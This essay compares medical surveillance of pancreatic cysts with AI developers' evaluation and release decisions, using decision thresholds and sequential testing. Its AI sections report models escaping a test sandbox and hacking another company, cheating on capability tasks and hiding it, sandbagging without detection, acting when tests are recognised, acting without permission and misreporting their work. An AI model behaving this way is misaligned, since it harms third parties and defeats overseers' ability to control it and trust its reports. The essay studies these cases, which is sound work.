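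Removing the cyst and ignoring it are both risky. Fewer than one in ten people with the main form of pancreatic cancer survive five years. *Pancreatic Cystic Neoplasms* (Mohapatra, Krishna and Pannala, 2023) puts the risk of death from pancreatic surgery at 2.1% and the risk of complications at 30%. So doctors scan the cyst again and have to decide how long to keep doing so.

In 2015 the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) advised stopping surveillance after five years if a pancreatic cyst under 3 centimetres had no solid part, had not widened the main duct and had not changed. Most other guidelines of the period recommended continuing for as long as the patient was fit for surgery. The table applies five guidelines to a 1.2-centimetre cyst that never changes, in a patient who is 65 when doctors find it and stays fit for surgery until 80. The schedules come from Pollini and colleagues,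 Keane and Afghani's *A Review of the Diagnosis and Management of Premalignant Pancreatic Cystic Lesions* (2021) and, for the 2024 Kyoto guideline, *Surveillance of non-resected branch-duct intraductal papillary mucinous neoplasms*.

| Guideline | Follow-up scans by age 80 | What ends surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| AGA (2015) | 3 | Five years without change |
| Kyoto (2024) | 4 if it stops at five years, 10 if not | Optional after five stable years, or when the patient is unfit for surgery or has a life expectancy under ten years |
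| American College of Radiology (2017) | 5 to 10 | Ten years without change |
| Fukuoka (2017) | 10 | The patient is no longer fit for surgery |
| European (2018) | 16 | The patient is no longer fit for surgery |

The same patient could thus have three scans or sixteen for a harmless cyst. None of the guidelines has strong evidence behind it. According to Keane and Afghani, the AGA's five-year rule rested on a single study, in which no patient developed invasive cancer after five years. That study included only cysts under 2 centimetres, while the rule covers cysts up to 3. The AGA's own committee rated all the evidence on managing these cysts as very low quality. Pollini and colleagues report that the Fukuoka guideline relies mostly on expert opinion, and that few cancer surgeons adopted the AGA's advice on stopping.

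Guidance has since moved cautiously towards the AGA's position. The Kyoto guideline, which replaced Fukuoka, made stopping an option. *The Differential Diagnosis and Management of Pancreatic Cystic Neoplasms* (2025), a German review, says that monitoring can end after five years if the cyst is small and unchanged and the patient has no risk factors. *Pancreatic cystic lesions* (2026), an article on the AGA's news site, says only that doctors could consider stopping at that point.

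### Whether the risk falls with time

The five-year rule makes most sense if dangerous cysts show warning signs early, because the yearly risk of cancer should then fall as the stable years add up. The largest study Keane and Afghani review followed 1,404 patients with IPMNs, and they report a cancer incidence of 2.9% at 5 years, 5.9% at 10 and 14% at 15. Other published figures for the same patients are slightly higher, at 3.3%, 6.6% and 15%.

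The first set of figures works out at a risk of about 0.6% a year in the first five years, 0.6% in the next five and 1.8% in the five after that. These rates give no evidence that time separates the dangerous cysts from the harmless ones. The late rise is less certain, since patients who are still attending after 15 years are older and may differ from those who left. But the smallest cysts in the study, under 15 millimetres, show nearly the same flat pattern without the late rise, as their incidence of 2.2%, 4.6% and 7.4% works out at between 0.4% and 0.6% a year throughout.

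Part of the explanation may be that many of the cancers don't come from the cyst. *Clinical trajectory of intraductal papillary mucinous neoplasms progressing to pancreatic carcinomas* reports 100 cancers among 3,437 patients with IPMNs over 19,795 person-years of follow-up, or about 0.5 per 100 patients a year. Fifty of those cancers arose elsewhere in the pancreas. Urgesi, Pagnini and colleagues (2026), in *Intraductal Papillary Mucinous Neoplasm (IPMN) of the Pancreas*, describe an increasingly common view that the cyst is a sign that the whole organ is prone to cancer. If so, finding that a cyst hasn't changed is reassuring about the cyst but reveals little about the rest of the pancreas.

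Other studies find far lower rates. Pollini and colleagues cite research by Lawrence and colleagues on branch-duct IPMNs that had been stable for five years, in which 31 patients per 100,000 developed pancreatic cancer each year, compared with an expected 7. That is more than four times the normal risk, but it amounts to 24 extra cancers a year per 100,000 people under surveillance, and the total rate is about a sixteenth of the 0.5% above. In the earlier example, a yearly scan needs a risk of 0.27% to be worthwhile. By that arithmetic, a doctor who believes the higher rate should scan for life, while one who believes the lower rate should stop at once.

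How often researchers find cancer in cysts probably depends a good deal on which patients they study. Keane, Dadds and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical and radiological features that predict malignant transformation in cystic lesions*, point out that specialist centres see more cancers than are found in community studies, because surrounding hospitals send them the riskiest patients. The guidelines are mostly written by specialists, who apply what they have seen in referred patients to everyone whose scan happens to show a cyst.

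### What one programme achieved

Keane and colleagues reviewed the records of 570 patients with pancreatic cysts whom a London cancer centre placed under surveillance between 2000 and 2013. Median follow-up was about seven years, although many patients dropped out after the first year.

Of the 570 patients, 19 (3%) eventually had surgery. Nine of the 19 turned out to have a type of cyst with no potential for cancer, after a median of three years under surveillance. Two of the 160 patients who had pancreatic surgery at the centre, most of them without surveillance first, died within 30 days. At that rate, there was roughly a one in nine chance that at least one of the nine patients would die within 30 days of having a harmless cyst removed.

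Ten patients (2%) developed pancreatic cancer, and only two of them had it removed. One of the two had a recurrence 13 months later. Five of the other eight had already left the programme because they were no longer fit for surgery. Doctors had discharged two more after mistaking their cysts for inflammatory ones, and the eighth refused surgery after the cancer had become inoperable. Most of the cancers appeared within two years of the cyst's discovery, but 30% took more than five.

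These numbers don't show that the surveillance was worthless. The centre sent the most suspicious cysts straight to surgery, and 38% of those contained cancer, so the patients left under surveillance had the least to gain. It may also be unfair to count cancers against the programme when they occurred in people who had stopped having scans. But among 570 patients followed for several years, surveillance led to nine operations that removed harmless cysts and at most two that were useful. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether either of those two patients lived longer because of the surveillance.

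### Testing a rule for stopping

Surgeons in Verona proposed criteria for ending surveillance of pancreatic cysts they regarded as trivial. After five years without any worrying change, a patient can stop if they are at least 75 and the cyst has stayed under 30 millimetres, or at least 65 and it has stayed at 15 millimetres or less. The early evidence for these criteria was thin. Pollini and colleagues report that patients over 65 who had been stable for five years had 3.8 times the pancreatic cancer rate of the general population. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 11.2, so the data were compatible with both no added risk and eleven times the risk. *GerPaCyst*, the protocol for a German cyst registry, notes that median follow-up in the Verona study was less than five years.

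Ricci, D'Ambra and colleagues (2026), in *Discontinuing Surveillance of Low‐Risk Branch‐Duct Intraductal Papillary Mucinous Neoplasms in Routine Practice*, applied the criteria to 392 patients in Bologna who had low-risk cysts. They counted new "worrisome features", such as faster growth or a thickened wall, which call for a closer look. Of patients who had been stable for two years, 14.3% developed such a feature in the following five, compared with 12.5% of those who had been stable for five years. The difference could easily be due to chance, so here too the risk of a change barely depended on how long the cyst had been stable.

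However, the changes may matter less over time. Three patients had cancer or high-grade dysplasia, meaning cells close to becoming cancer, and none had been stable for four years or more. Ricci and colleagues suggest that a cyst is trivial "when the changes it shows no longer modify its management", even if it is still changing. The same standard separates a useful test from overtesting. They also warn that the finding is based on few patients, and that other researchers have seen cancers well after the fifth year.

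The rule would have discharged 101 of the 392 patients. Five of them later developed a worrisome feature, but none had cancer or high-grade dysplasia. This is weaker support than it looks because the sample is small. In the Verona group, 24 of 1,617 patients still under surveillance after five years (1.5%) turned out to have one or the other. At that rate, we would expect one or two cases among 101 patients, and would see none 22% of the time. Ricci and colleagues therefore call their result compatible with safety, not proof of it.

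Under the rule, age probably justifies stopping better than stability does. If the yearly risk is roughly constant, being 75 is a good reason to stop, but five stable years are a weak one. When Ricci and colleagues shortened the required period to three years, the rule still missed no high-grade lesion, and the savings rose by about 80%.

Those savings were small. The rule saved €79,316 for every 1,000 patients who entered surveillance, or about €79 each. Each year after the fifth cost about €104, compared with an average of €180 over the whole period, because doctors order most of the scans early on. Using the average cost for the later years therefore overstates the savings from stopping by about three quarters. Ricci and colleagues then priced the scans in fourteen health systems and found that the same rule saved between €42,000 and €170,000 per 1,000 patients. The range reflects differences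 in prices as much as differences in medicine. A year of surveillance costs €79 in Japan and €318 at one Swedish region's list prices.

The savings were also small because patients had only two-thirds of the scans in the protocol, owing to limited MRI capacity and missed appointments. If they had had all of them, the rule would have saved more than twice as much. A programme with no end date can therefore shrink through neglect, without anyone deciding which patients could safely leave it. Ricci and colleagues conclude that a health service trying to save money should look first at who enters surveillance, since the early years cost the most.

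Their cost figures leave out travel, time off work and worry. The evidence on worry is mixed. One study they cite compares life under surveillance to sitting beneath the sword of Damocles, while another found a low psychological burden.

### Surveillance that reaches an answer

Lung nodules, small spots that often turn up on chest scans, come closer to the first model. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, published guidelines in 2017 that base the length of follow-up on how fast the disease grows. Follow-up of a solid nodule 6 to 8 millimetres across usually ends after 18 to 24 months, because most solid lung cancers double in volume within about 400 days. At that rate, a nodule's volume would increase about 3.5 times in two years and its diameter would go from 6 to 9 millimetres, a difference that a scan can show. Some cancers grow more slowly and appear as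 hazy spots, known as ground-glass nodules, so the guidelines extend their follow-up to five years.

Prostate cancer monitoring has no fixed end, but it leads to decisions. The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate region to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Men in the monitoring group had regular blood tests for PSA, a protein made by the prostate, and their doctors reviewed the case if the level rose markedly. Hamdy and colleagues published the 15-year results in 2023.

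| Group | Died of prostate cancer | Cancer spread to other parts of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Active monitoring | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Surgery | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| Radiotherapy | 2.9% | 5.0% |

The differences in deaths are small enough to be due to chance. After 15 years, about 61% of the monitored men had had surgery or radiotherapy, while about a quarter were alive and had never needed any treatment for the cancer. The cancer spread in about twice as many of the monitored men as in the other groups, and 15 years may be too short for that to affect the number of deaths. Some men may also have switched to treatment out of worry. Even so, a man choosing between monitoring and surgery can see what he might gain and lose.

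Mohapatra and colleagues report that no randomised study has established the best schedule for monitoring pancreatic cysts, and Ricci and colleagues write that none of the three major guidelines rests on evidence that prolonged surveillance reduces deaths. The disease also differs from prostate cancer. In the ProtecT trial, treatment for prostate cancer usually still worked when doctors began it late, whereas eight of the ten London patients who developed pancreatic cancer never had it removed.

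### When only frailty ends the surveillance

Most cyst guidelines recommend stopping surveillance once the patient can no longer have surgery. This makes sense, because a scan can't help if it could only lead to an operation the patient can't have. But Mohapatra and colleagues point out that none of the guidelines explains how to assess fitness for surgery, and the American College of Gastroenterology's *Surveillance of Branch Duct IPMN* finds little guidance on when to stop.

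A patient who leaves for this reason learns nothing new about the cyst. The yearly risk is the same at discharge as when the doctors found the cyst if it is constant, and higher if it rises with age. Years of scans have neither ruled out cancer nor led to treatment, and the interim default of leaving the cyst alone has become permanent without anyone choosing it. Most patients will die of something else. *Survival Analysis and Risk for Progression of Intraductal Papillary Mucinous Neoplasia* reports that 33 of 395 patients under surveillance died, four of them from pancreatic cancer. In the Bologna study, 36 patients died, none from the cyst.

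Since doctors can foresee this ending, they can plan for it much earlier. The Hospitalist, reporting on the AGA's 2015 guideline, says that people who are already poor candidates for surgery shouldn't enter surveillance. The Kyoto guideline allows doctors to stop when life expectancy falls below ten years, which may be well before an operation becomes impossible. In the constant-risk example, scanning stopped being worthwhile when B had fallen by about half, while the patient could still have had the operation. A doctor who waits until the patient is unfit for surgery will usually have ordered several scans that weren't worthwhile.

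For younger patients, the prospect of endless scans can be a reason to operate now. A 45-year-old with a constant risk of 0.5% a year has about a 16% chance of cancer by 80. The Fukuoka guideline therefore suggests considering surgery for younger patients with cysts over 2 centimetres. But Pollini and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of operations for IPMNs under current guidelines remove low-risk growths that doctors could have left in place. Surgery doesn't end surveillance, because cancer can arise in the remaining pancreas. Mohapatra and colleagues report that all the guidelines recommend further monitoring after an IPMN has been removed.

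## AI evaluations that leave the question open

An AI developer with a newly trained model has much the same choices as a doctor with an undiagnosed patient. It can release the model, withhold or restrict it, or evaluate it further, which means testing its abilities or behavior. A dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into well-protected computers, corresponds to the hidden condition, and withholding the model or limiting what users can do with it corresponds to treatment. Evaluations often end without an answer, though they rarely go on for years as scans of a cyst do.

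### The three zones for a new model

Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, B the expected harm that withholding the model would prevent if it does, and H the value that users would lose if it doesn't. B is an expected harm because a model can have the capability without anyone misusing it.

If B is 100 and H is 10, the treatment threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. With an evaluation that is right nine times in ten and does 0.2 units of harm, the middle zone runs from 1.3% to 46%. A developer that puts the probability at 1% should release the model, one that puts it at 10% should evaluate it first, and one that puts it at 60% should withhold it.

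Unlike deaths in a trial, the attacks that an unreleased model would have made possible can't be counted, so in practice nobody knows B. Developers therefore describe their thresholds in words. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has levels named High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. "Many" and "hardened" are matters of degree, so the definition will give no clear yes or no for some models, which is the difficulty Lamport described.

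### Who decides, and what happens meanwhile

When a developer postpones its decision on releasing a model, outsiders can't use or misuse the model, but the developer may still use it internally. On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced its doubts about a model called Astra, it paused only the internal work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and evaluation was continuing, while many other tasks remained on hold.

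A model can cause harm even if the company hasn't released it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system broke out of a secured test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also apologised because its models had accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation.

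In the threshold formulas, such accidents count toward R, the harm of the test. If R in the example rose from 0.2 to 5, the middle zone would shrink to the range from 6.6% to 21%. A developer with a leaky test environment should therefore fix it before ordering more tests, and OpenAI paused work to do this.

A regulator usually deals with a model that is already on sale, so by default the model stays available until the regulator acts. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer doesn't need permission to release a general-purpose model, but the European Commission can investigate later and order restrictions or a recall.

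Governments can also restrict a model while questions about its safety remain open. On 12 June 2026, the United States applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The dispute seems to have been about whether users could get around Fable 5's safety restrictions. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of a broad method for doing so, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Users lost access for 19 days because the government acted before the two sides agreed on the facts.

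Florida's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, has asked a court for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. According to the Korea Times article, his demands include a halt to developing new models without additional safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would let regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

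### Tests that reach their ceiling

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

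| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

Even an honest model would have been hard to measure with this suite. The organisation regards the suite's results as unreliable above 16 hours because only five of its 228 tasks are that long. A model that could complete 80% of all tasks of that length would complete three or fewer of the five about a quarter of the time, and one that could complete only 30% would complete three or more about a sixth of the time. Rerunning the five tasks would reveal more about those tasks but little about others of the same length, so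 further testing with this suite would add little.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The evaluation itself contributed little to METR's estimate of the model's capability.

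An evaluation leaves the decision open only when its plausible results lie on both sides of the threshold. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. Despite this wide interval, METR called the model a low-risk improvement, because nothing in that range was long enough to cause concern.

Developers can also replace a test once a model gets the top score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks that use known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

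The new test could still distinguish one model from the next. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's evaluation with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, gained control of the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, the new model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model solved the 15 hardest challenges.

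Safety tests reach a ceiling too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had near-perfect scores on them. Such a score shows that a model resists the attacks in the test, but it can't show whether the next model will resist new attacks better or worse.

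### When an evaluation finds nothing

Failing to find a capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. The evaluators may have had too little time or given the model poor tools. Suppose an evaluation finds a dangerous capability in 60% of the models that have it and never finds it in the others. A developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has the capability, and the evaluation finds nothing. The probability falls to 0.12/0.82, or about 15%, which is still above the 9% threshold for withholding the model. If the evaluation misses the capability because of its methods, repeating it with the same methods won't lower the probability further.

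After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests that gave a model extremely hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

If there had been 100 tests, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have had about a one in twenty chance of passing them all. Over a million real tasks of the same kind, it would misbehave about 30,000 times. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than its predecessor.

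In June, METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to evade detection. Astra's clean record in September could mean that OpenAI had corrected the behavior, and the company's other tests support that reading. But the record alone cannot rule out that Astra had learned to evade detection.

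Adding evaluators doesn't always bring agreement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises several assessments of GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to help with biological weapons. OpenAI's own tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra, while the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. In cybersecurity, Irregular found no improvement on GPT-6 Astra, but the British government's AI Security Institute placed the new model among the most capable. The evaluators used different tests, so their results could all be correct. But it is hard to derive a single probability of danger from them, because each test measures a different kind of danger.

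### Results that arrive late

Some evaluations take so long that the models change before the results are ready. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. Of the 153 participants, one group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

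AI may still have helped. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, to detect a doubling reliably.

Active Site published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced the models in the trial with more capable ones. The trial was still useful for measuring how hard the laboratory work is for beginners. But a developer that delayed a mid-2025 release until the results came out would have waited more than six months for an interval that included both harm and help. A larger trial would have narrowed the interval, but recruiting and supervising four times as many people would probably have taken even longer.

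### Acting without an answer

When evaluations are inconclusive, developers have mostly treated the model as if it were dangerous. Under this approach, called precautionary classification, the developer assigns the model to the higher risk level, adds the safeguards that level requires, and releases it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model could give significant help to someone trying to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models, so it added stronger protection against theft and misuse, which it described as provisional. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for the user, as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. In February 2026, it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex,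 a model for writing software.

Precautionary classification is attractive because safeguards usually sacrifice less of a model's benefit than withholding it does. In the earlier example, withholding prevents 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous and loses 10 units of benefit if it is safe. Suppose safeguards prevent 80 of the 100 units of harm and lose only 1 unit of benefit if the model is safe, through refused requests and delays. Safeguards are then better than unrestricted release when the probability of danger is above 1/81, or about 1.2%, and withholding is better than safeguards only when that probability is above about 31%.

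At a probability of 10%, withholding brings an average gain of 1 unit and safeguards bring 7.1. A perfect test would bring 10, because the developer could withhold a dangerous model and release a safe one freely. The test would therefore add 9 units if withholding were the only alternative to free release, but it adds only 2.9 when safeguards are available. A developer with good safeguards has much less reason to delay a release to learn what the model can do.

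This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the safeguards work. If they prevented only 30 of the 100 units of harm, the perfect test would again be worth 7.9. Precautionary classification changes the question from whether the model is dangerous to whether its safeguards are good enough, and answering that also requires tests.

The table adds two later cases to the three from 2025 and early 2026.

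| Model | What was in doubt | What the developer did | Time from public doubt to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Help with weapons, mainly biological | Released it with stricter safeguards | Same day |
| ChatGPT agent | High level in biology | Released it with stricter safeguards | Same day |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High level in cybersecurity | Released it with stricter safeguards | Same day |
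| GPT-6 Astra | Critical level in cybersecurity | Released it with stricter safeguards and limited cyber access | 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Honesty and acting without permission | Did not release it | None; a successor came out after 50 days |

"Same day" refers only to the public part of the doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the classification with the release, so the evaluations and internal debate must have come earlier.

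Calling safeguards "provisional" can also obscure that nobody knows whether they are needed. Once Anthropic had added the safeguards to Opus 4, it had little need to find out whether the model required them, and it soon released more capable models that raised the same concern. Nobody had to wait for the answer, but if the restrictions were unnecessary, users who lost something to them had no date on which to expect a review.

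### Twenty-seven days for Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best-documented case of a developer that waited. In a notice on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would expand safety testing and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

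Only part of the delay to Astra came from doubt about its abilities, because a separate pause was already affecting OpenAI's work. After the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In a further evaluation led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. Two days later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

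The evaluations thus answered the question in 25 days. But the answer probably had little effect on the release date, because OpenAI had begun to strengthen its safeguards as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. The company said it delayed parts of the release "while we strengthened and tested protections". Most of the wait seems to have been for the safeguards to be ready, which is a reasonable thing to wait for even when the evaluation result is certain.

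Some of the results suggest that the time was well spent. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company warned that the protections might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

OpenAI released Astra while other questions about it were still open. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour, had become less dependable evidence. When testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations without being noticed, it could. OpenAI went ahead because its other evaluations showed that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it said it would continue to investigate. This is the opposite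 of endless testing, and whether the open question should have changed the decision is disputed.

### The version OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's evaluations did find a fault in the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned an October release, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, but researchers found that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within users' limits. It was better at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes went ahead without permission and was less reliable in explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

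News reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or abandoned it. Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while the Korea Times wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI planned to find the cause of the fault and keep refining the underlying model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, the company did not say whether it would continue to test GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

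OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra rather than deferring its release. It had evidence that this version was worse than the one it had already released, and further tests were unlikely to make it acceptable, so it changed the model instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

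The new version did not completely fix the problem. In OpenAI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, meaning how closely a model's behavior matches its developer's intentions, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 was more honest than the version OpenAI had held back. OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 good enough to release and is investigating the omissions.

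### Days instead of months

Developers may test too little more often than too much. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that testing had revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

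Automation can speed up the known tests, but it helps less with finding a capability nobody has thought to look for. The calculation for slow-growing lesions applies here. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability and, if it has one, evaluators discover it at a rate of 0.5 a month. After a week without a discovery, the chance that the model has the capability is still 18%, while after six months it is 1.2%. A short evaluation that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the capability is absent, and a developer that treats it as an all-clear will make mistakes that a longer evaluation would prevent.

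Six months is also a long time for a model to remain the best available. The same company can make both errors, testing known abilities more often than it needs to while giving outsiders too little time to look for unknown ones. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. Any outside evaluators who began after that had less than four weeks before the release.

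### A thin record of indefinite deferral

As of December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have kept a finished AI model in evaluation for years without deciding what to do with it. Of the announcements that sound most like this, some described evaluations that soon ended, and others turned out to be decisions about the model.

In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of an open-weight model (Particle.news, *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*), saying it needed to run more safety tests. It had good reason to run them, because anyone could download the model's parameters once they were released, and OpenAI could never recall them. The tests did end, and OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, less than four weeks after the postponement.

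The longest wait was probably for GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full model because it feared misuse, released larger and larger versions during the year, and published the full model in November, nearly nine months after the announcement. But OpenAI observed how people used the smaller versions in the meantime, so each release was also a test.

Other models stayed out of public use because their developers restricted them. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, according to the ITPro article. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was postponing its next training run until January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

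The closest match to an open-ended deferral involves a feature rather than a model. OpenAI paused an adult mode for ChatGPT indefinitely after testing it, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Ends Sora and Shelves Adult ChatGPT in Shift to Enterprise*. The company was concentrating on business customers at the time, so the indefinite pause may have been a polite way to cancel the project.

A company could secretly hold back a model for a long time, leaving no public record of the delay. But developers have strong reasons not to, because each month of delay means lost sales and an opportunity for rivals. An official who loses nothing by waiting has no such reason. Long deferral is therefore more likely at a regulator than at a developer, and it would be harder to notice there because the model would remain on sale.

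## How rival releases and diffusion change the value of waiting

A developer that postpones a release to evaluate its model further can't stop other companies from releasing theirs. A doctor can usually still treat a patient when a test result arrives, but a developer may finish an evaluation and find that a rival already offers the capability it was withholding. A random deadline is an unpredictable moment after which a decision can no longer be made or no longer matters. For an AI developer, the most likely one is the arrival of a substitute, another AI system that gives users roughly the same capability.

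### Testing against a random deadline

In Wald's test, the two stopping lines stay fixed however long the series lasts. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, study the case where a deadline may cut the series short. A person must choose between two hypotheses after a run of noisy observations. The penalty is 1 for a wrong choice, a small amount c for each observation, and d for missing the deadline. The person knows how likely the deadline is at each moment, but not when it will fall.

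They prove that if the risk of the deadline never falls as time passes, the best stopping lines never move apart and typically converge. When the deadline is certain to come at the next step, the person should answer now, because even a blind guess carries an average penalty of only 0.5, and they assume that the penalty for missing the deadline is at least that large. One step earlier, only a person who is almost undecided should take another observation. Working backwards gives lines that start far apart and meet at the end.

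Uncertainty about the date makes the lines close sooner. In the simulations, the deadline falls after 40 steps on average. Someone who knows that it will fall very near step 40 can wait for strong evidence until late in the series, while someone who thinks it might fall at step 25 has to settle for weaker evidence earlier. Raising d, the penalty for missing the deadline, shifts the lines earlier only in proportion to the logarithm of d, because a deadline expected around step 40 is so unlikely to fall much earlier.

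Frazier and Yu also state that the lines must eventually meet whenever the deadline is sure to come, but their proof works only if the risk of it arriving at the next step eventually becomes large. Suppose that risk stays at one in 40, with their values of c = 0.001 and d = 2, and each observation favors the right answer 55% of the time. At even odds, guessing has an expected loss of 0.5. Making one more observation and then deciding has an expected loss of about 0.49, made up of 2/40 for the deadline, 0.975 × 0.45 for a wrong answer and 0.001 for the observation. Waiting is therefore slightly better than guessing at even odds, at every step. The constant risk adds the same expected loss each time, which brings the lines closer together but doesn't make them meet.

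The result also depends on d, the person's loss from missing the deadline. If d is below 0.5, an undecided person may prefer to let time run out, and Frazier and Yu note that the lines may then move apart as the deadline approaches. An official who is blamed for a wrong decision but not for one that events have made irrelevant is in this position, and has more reason to keep testing as the deadline gets closer.

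### Refusing and deferring

In Campbell and colleagues' hiring model, the random deadline comes when the applicant takes another job. They assume that strong applicants find other jobs sooner than weak ones, so an applicant who is still available is a little less likely to be strong, whatever happened in the interviews.

In one numerical example, a good hire helps the company as much as a bad one hurts it, and strong applicants leave at a rate of 1 per unit of time while weak ones leave at 0.4. After one unit of time, the odds that a remaining applicant is strong have fallen by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. If the company must decide then, it should make an offer only if the probability that the applicant is strong, based on the interviews alone, is at least 65%, compared with 50% if everyone left at the same rate.

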